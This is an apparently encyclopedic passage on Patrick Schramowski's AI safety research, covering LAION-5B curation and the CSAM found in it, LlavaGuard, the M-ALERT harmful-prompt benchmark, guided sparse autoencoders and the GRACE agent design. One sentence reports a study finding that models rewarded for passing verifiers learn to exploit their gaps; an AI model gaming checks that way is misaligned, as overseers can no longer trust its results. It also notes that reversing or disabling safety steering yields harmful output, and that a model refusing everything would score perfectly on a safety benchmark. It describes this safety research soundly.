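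Schramowski quotes the remark about beauty in his thesis and replies that reflecting the ugliness and cruelty is valuable too, because without this knowledge a machine cannot tell right from wrong. The SLD paper applies this to image generators and advises against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data, since a model trained without any such content probably cannot steer away from it. But it says developers must curate a dataset further if they cannot reliably control the risks.

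The two sides agree on the facts but not on what to do about them. The country test confirms Birhane and Prabhu's warning that a model reproduces what is ugly in its data, and Schramowski presented it that way. His argument about what to do is stronger for classifiers than for generators. A classifier like Q16 has to recognize bad pictures, but developers can train it separately and then use it to help clean a generator's data. SLD works only if the generator has learned something about such pictures. Yet it worked about as well on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose training data had been filtered, as on version 1.4. This suggests that a generator can work with far less explicit material than LAION-5B contained. It doesn't refute Schramowski, because the filter missed some pictures and the developers had not filtered the text encoder's training data.

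### Illegal images and the cleaned re-release

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a paper on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to 404 Media, he found 3,226 suspected instances in LAION-5B, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. He searched partly by using hashes, digital fingerprints that identify known images.

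That is about one suspected image in 1.8 million, but every such image records a crime against a child. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) pointed out that a model may need only a few of them to produce many new and realistic ones. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes Thiel as saying that a scrape of the whole internet should have stayed within a research operation, if anyone made it at all. His report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible.

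LAION (2023) replied that its datasets contained only links, not images, and that it had developed its own strict filters. It took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline as a precaution. On 30 August 2024, after working with Stanford, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B in two versions, "research" and "research-safe". 404 Media reports that LAION removed 2,236 links that matched its partners' lists. Thiel praised the improvements but still wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn (ABC News, *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*). That same week, Runway ML took down an old version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images.

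The finding is damning for the dataset because LAION had meant to remove illegal images and its filter failed. The offer to let users decide what to exclude was never meant to cover this material. The paper's list of contributions credits Schramowski with tagging inappropriate content, not with the filter for illegal images. But he helped write the paper's case for publishing the dataset with its offensive content, and the SLD paper praised LAION's "valiant curating effort".

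The finding doesn't refute his argument about learning from ugliness, which doesn't depend on illegal images, but it does expose two problems that the argument leaves out. Some pictures harm the people in them whenever someone copies or views them, regardless of what a model learns. Knowledge that helps a model avoid something also helps the model produce it. The SLD paper notes that reversing the safety term would make a model generate inappropriate images. Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can also switch SLD off.

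Two 2025 language-model studies support different sides of the dispute. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small models on data containing different shares of toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text were more toxic before steering, but they also had a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Steering could then remove the toxicity with less damage to their other abilities, much as Schramowski had argued.

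In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead removed texts related to biological weapons before training. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing knowledge and had no detectable loss of unrelated abilities, but they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. The two studies addressed different problems, toxic language and weapons knowledge, and neither tested images. Still, the results suggest that training on bad data is easier to justify when a developer keeps control of the model and its safeguards. Stable Diffusion's developers gave up that control when they released the model for anyone to download.

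## Safety research at DFKI, 2023 to 2026

After Schramowski's doctorate, doctoral students and colleagues led most of his papers. The research expanded from images to chatbots in several languages and then to autonomous agents.

### LlavaGuard, a guard model with an editable policy

Q16 has a fixed notion of what is inappropriate that users can't change. *LlavaGuard* (2024) presented a guard model that takes a written safety policy as input along with each image. Lukas Helff was first author, with equal credit for Friedrich and Brack, and Schramowski was last author. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

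The standard policy has nine categories, including hate, violence, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty. For each one, it lists what an image should not show and what it can show, so the policy can ban nudity but allow it in medical teaching. A user can move items between the two lists or allow a whole category. LlavaGuard then rates the image as safe or unsafe and outputs the category and a written explanation.

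The researchers started from the Socio-Moral Image Database, which Schramowski had used for Q16. It contained many violent or hateful pictures but almost no sexual ones, so they added images from Google and Bing until every category had at least 100. People labelled each image with a category and a rating. A model trained only on these labels could memorise the standard policy. To prevent this, the researchers reused unsafe images with a policy that allowed the image's category, and changed the correct answer to "safe". In other copies, they allowed up to three unrelated categories and left the answer unchanged. They generated the written reasons automatically, using prompts that contained the correct rating and category.

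This produced 5,466 examples, of which the researchers kept 824 for testing. They trained 0.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of an existing vision-language model. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing gives 50%. The last column, derived from a combined score in the paper, shows how often a model accepted an image once the policy allowed its category.

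| Model | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe images caught | Policy exceptions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| LlavaGuard, 0.5 billion | 89% | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 56% | 82% |
| ImageGuard | 71% | 83% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50% | 1% | 100% |

Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision followed every exception only because it labeled nearly everything safe. Meta designed it for a different task, checking conversations about images. ImageGuard caught most unsafe images but kept flagging them after the policy changed.

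LlavaGuard had an advantage in this test because its training and test images came from the same collection and were labelled under the same scheme. The researchers also asked people to check its verdicts on real and generated images from five other sources. People agreed with 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the written reasons. This is better evidence that LlavaGuard works on images from other sources, although seeing a verdict and a plausible reason may have made people more likely to agree. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison with it is weak evidence of how LlavaGuard would perform against today's general models.

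LlavaGuard rated about 20,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million images as unsafe, half as many as Q16 had flagged. It put 36,000 images in the category of weapons and drugs but rated only 11,000 of them as violating the policy. The researchers looked through the images Q16 had flagged and found that it had not separated harmless pictures of weapons from objectionable ones. LlavaGuard also detected an explicit nude that ImageNet labels "bath tub".

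The small version takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, one processor would need about 27 hours for ImageNet and about 14 years for LAION-5B.

LlavaGuard leaves disagreements about norms to whoever writes the policy. This is useful to a company that operates in countries with different cannabis laws, but Helff and colleagues warn that someone could also use the model to suppress content from marginalised groups.

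### Safety in several languages

Schramowski was also second author, after Friedrich, of *Fair Diffusion* (2023), which is about instructing image generators to be fairer. In 2025 the two reported with Hämmerl and others that multilingual image generators magnify gender stereotypes and that rewording the prompt may do little to prevent this.

*ALERT* (2024), with Simone Tedeschi as first author and Schramowski as third, is a benchmark for language models. It contains more than 45,000 English prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, sorted by type of risk. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), by Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, with Schramowski again third, then introduced M-ALERT, which contains 15,000 such prompts in each of five languages: English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

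Three systems translated each prompt, and the researchers kept the version with the highest automatic quality score. They dropped the 0.2% of prompts for which no translation was good enough. Human reviewers rated a sample of the translations 0.95 out of 1 on average. About 40 models answered the prompts, and another model, Llama Guard 3, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers called a model safe in a language if at least 99% of its answers in that language were classified as safe.

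None of the ten models examined in detail reached 99% safe answers in all five languages. Google's Gemma 2 came closest, reaching that level in Spanish, French and Italian. The table shows the share of safe answers in each language for four of the other models. The last column gives the share of prompts that received the same verdict in all five languages.

| Model | English | German | Spanish | French | Italian | Same verdict |
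|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 95.9% | 96.8% | 95.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.6% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 89.4% |
| Aya 23 8B | 68.8% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 44.7% |

Friedrich and colleagues take the last column as a sign that the inconsistency is worse than the single-language scores suggest. That conclusion is too strong for a model like QwQ. If a model gives safe answers 98% of the time in each language and its failures are independent across languages, all five answers will be safe for 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of prompts. The models' outputs were also partly random, so the same English prompt might have produced different answers if given twice.

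The differences within single categories are much harder to explain by chance. Llama 3 responded safely to every English prompt about tax crime but to only 68% of the Italian ones. Llama 3.1 responded safely to 97% of the German prompts about propaganda but to only 55% of the English ones, even though English is its main language. The researchers checked the translations and verdicts by hand and concluded that the models' safety training was uneven.

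People can disagree about what counts as unsafe, however. One English answer that failed was a mock news report in which Donald Trump declares himself the greatest burger connoisseur of all time. When the researchers left out propaganda and cannabis, on which laws and opinions differ, overall scores rose by about 2%. They consider it a strength of the benchmark that users can drop categories that don't fit their own rules.

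Llama Guard 3 can make mistakes, and it belongs to the same family as some of the models it evaluated. Some developers may also have trained their models on ALERT, which had been public for months. All the prompts are harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, and *ALERT* therefore recommends testing helpfulness separately.

In 2024, Schramowski and Brack helped release Occiglot, a family of open language models for European languages. Schramowski also contributed to Community OSCAR, an open collection of multilingual web text. The M-ALERT team tried Occiglot and Llama models as translators but found that they often answered the prompts instead of translating them, or replied in the wrong language. Schramowski is also one of around 100 authors on each of two papers about safety benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. Bertie Vidgen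 was first author of the 2024 paper and Shaona Ghosh of the 2025 one.

### Finding and steering concepts inside a language model

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) deals with what happens inside a model, whereas M-ALERT and LlavaGuard assess only a model's inputs or outputs. The paper appeared at NeurIPS. Ruben Härle and Friedrich contributed equally to it, and Schramowski was sixth of seven authors.

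As a language model processes a text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called activations. In the version of Llama 3 used here, the list has 4,096 numbers. A concept such as "toxic" or "telephone number" involves many of these numbers, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network designed to untangle them. Its encoder turns the 4,096 numbers into a longer list of 24,576, which researchers call features, then keeps the 2,048 largest and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder must then rebuild the original activations from the features that remain. Because only a few features can be active at once, researchers hope that each will represent a single concept, or be "monosemantic". But an ordinary SAE is trained without concept labels, so it may have no clear feature for the concept a developer needs.

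Härle and colleagues devised a score for how well a single feature captures a concept. It needs texts with and without the concept, labelled in advance:

1. Find the one feature that best separates the two groups, and call its accuracy *a*.
2. Remove this feature and find the accuracy *b* of the next best one. If the first feature had captured the whole concept, *b* would fall to 0.5, the level of guessing. The local score is 2 × (*a* − *b*).
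3. Put the feature back and add others one by one. The global score is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy over *a*.
4. Multiply *a* by the average of the local and global scores.

For example, the best feature of an ordinary SAE detected Shakespearean style with an accuracy of 0.69, and the next best with 0.68, so the local score was only 0.02. The global score was 0.80, giving a final score of 0.69 × (0.02 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.28, where 1 would be perfect.

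To improve on this, the researchers built the Guided Sparse Autoencoder (G-SAE). It reserves one feature for each chosen concept and adds a second training penalty, which grows when the reserved feature is low for a text that contains the concept or high for one that does not. For Shakespearean style, the reserved feature reached an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the next best feature, and the final score doubled to 0.57. For 24 kinds of private information, such as names and addresses, the average score rose from 0.28 to 0.62. The toxicity score rose less, from 0.26 to 0.37, perhaps because toxicity covers several things, such as hate speech and swearing.

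Once a concept has its own feature, a developer can also turn it up or down. The decoder contains a direction **d** for each feature. Like MoralDirection, it is a line along which something increases or decreases, but here the developer adds it to the activations **x** while the model is writing:

new activations = **x** + *α* × (‖**x**‖ / ‖**d**‖) × **d**

The fraction scales **d** to the length of **x**, and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* suppresses the concept. With made-up numbers, if **x** is (3, 4), **d** is (0, 1) and *α* is −0.2, the new activations are (3, 4) − 0.2 × 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 3). The language model's own parameters stay the same.

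The researchers compared G-SAE with other steering methods by averaging two ratings, one for whether the text had the desired property and one for the quality of its language. G-SAE was only slightly better than the best older methods at avoiding toxicity (0.98 against 0.97, with 0.89 for no steering). Its lead was larger for Shakespearean style (0.72 against 0.66) and for avoiding private information (0.53 against 0.47).

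*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) criticises the score for requiring labels for every concept and proposes one that needs none. The objection also applies to G-SAE's reserved features, which can isolate only concepts that someone has labelled. The other features learn without labels, as in an ordinary SAE, and can reveal unexpected concepts, but the second penalty does not push them to isolate one concept each. G-SAE's higher scores are unsurprising because the researchers trained it to do what the score measures. Härle and colleagues acknowledge that labelling many concepts quickly becomes impractical and that the same technique could make a model more toxic.

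### GRACE, a moral module for AI agents

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla et al., 2026) proposed a way to control what an AI agent may do, such as sending messages or making calls, whereas steering adjusts how a model writes. Felix Jahn was the first author, Schramowski the fourth and the DFKI researcher Kevin Baum the last.

They object that most agents use a single opaque system to decide both what is allowed and what works best. Nobody can then see why the agent did something, or correct its moral judgement separately from its skills. GRACE splits the decision into three parts:

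- The moral module works out which types of action are permissible, such as "protect this information" or "report this risk".
- The decision-making module contains the original agent and chooses a concrete step that serves its goal within those limits.
- The guard checks the step and blocks it if it doesn't fit a permitted type.

The moral module uses explicit logic instead of a neural network. It holds rules of the form "if this fact is true, it counts in favour of this type of action", and a ranking that settles some conflicts between them. In his thesis, Schramowski had suggested keeping part of a model's moral knowledge outside its trained parameters, where people could edit it, and GRACE does this.

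New rules come from corrections by a moral advisor, who may be a person or a committee. The advisor states what the agent did wrong, what type of action it should have chosen, and why. The moral module then checks whether it had permitted the correct type of action. If it had, the fault lies with one of the other two parts, and the module passes the correction on. If not, the module turns the advisor's reason into a new rule and ranks it above every rule that applied in that case.

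The paper works through an imaginary therapy assistant, which it explicitly doesn't present as an endorsement of AI therapy. The assistant starts with two rules:

1. If information is private, protect it.
2. If the patient expresses a wish, follow it. This outranks rule 1.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so rule 1 applies and the assistant can't tell the emergency services where to go. It does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable, and the moral module adds a rule:

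3. If harm is foreseeable, report it. This outranks rule 1.

Next, a patient writes the same thing but asks the assistant not to intervene. Rule 3 now overrides privacy but conflicts with rule 2, and neither rule outranks the other. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the danger or respecting the patient's wish. The decision-making module chooses to call for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

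The example shows how a person can trace and correct a decision. But in the second conversation, the hardest moral question is left to the opaque decision-making module, although GRACE was supposed to handle such questions outside it. The assistant could have left the patient alone without breaking any rule. An advisor could then rank rule 3 above rule 2, but in this design such corrections come after the mistake. The logic also depends on recognising facts such as "harm is foreseeable" in ordinary language, where errors are likely.

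GRACE is so far mainly a design. Lisa Dargasz, the third author, has written two prototypes, one of them for language models. The team is developing a full version and still has to test how much the moral limits reduce an agent's performance, how reliably the agent keeps to them, and whether the system can learn from real human advisors.

### Guarantees and human oversight

CERTAIN published Schramowski's research question while he was on its executive board. He asked how safeguards, precise specifications and verification can provide "high-assurance quantitative guarantees" that autonomous, general-purpose AI systems avoid harmful behaviour in safety-critical settings. Such a guarantee might be a proven upper limit on how often a system fails under stated conditions. A test result is weaker. For example, LlavaGuard caught 91% of the unsafe images in one test set, but it could miss a larger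 share in another.

GRACE comes closest to this goal, because a guard can check an agent's actions against rules written in logic. The strength of the guarantee would depend on the application, and Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings the check may be "probabilistic at best". *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), which Schramowski co-wrote, found another weakness in automatic checks. Models rewarded for passing one can learn to exploit its gaps instead of solving the task.

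According to DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* (2026), Schramowski also organised a workshop on human oversight of AI in Paris in February 2026, with Baum, Markus Langer of the University of Freiburg and Johann Laux of the University of Oxford. The workshop was part of the conference at which the team presented GRACE. Participants discussed how oversight differs from other kinds of human involvement and how to make it effective for current systems and future agents, with the EU's AI regulation in mind.
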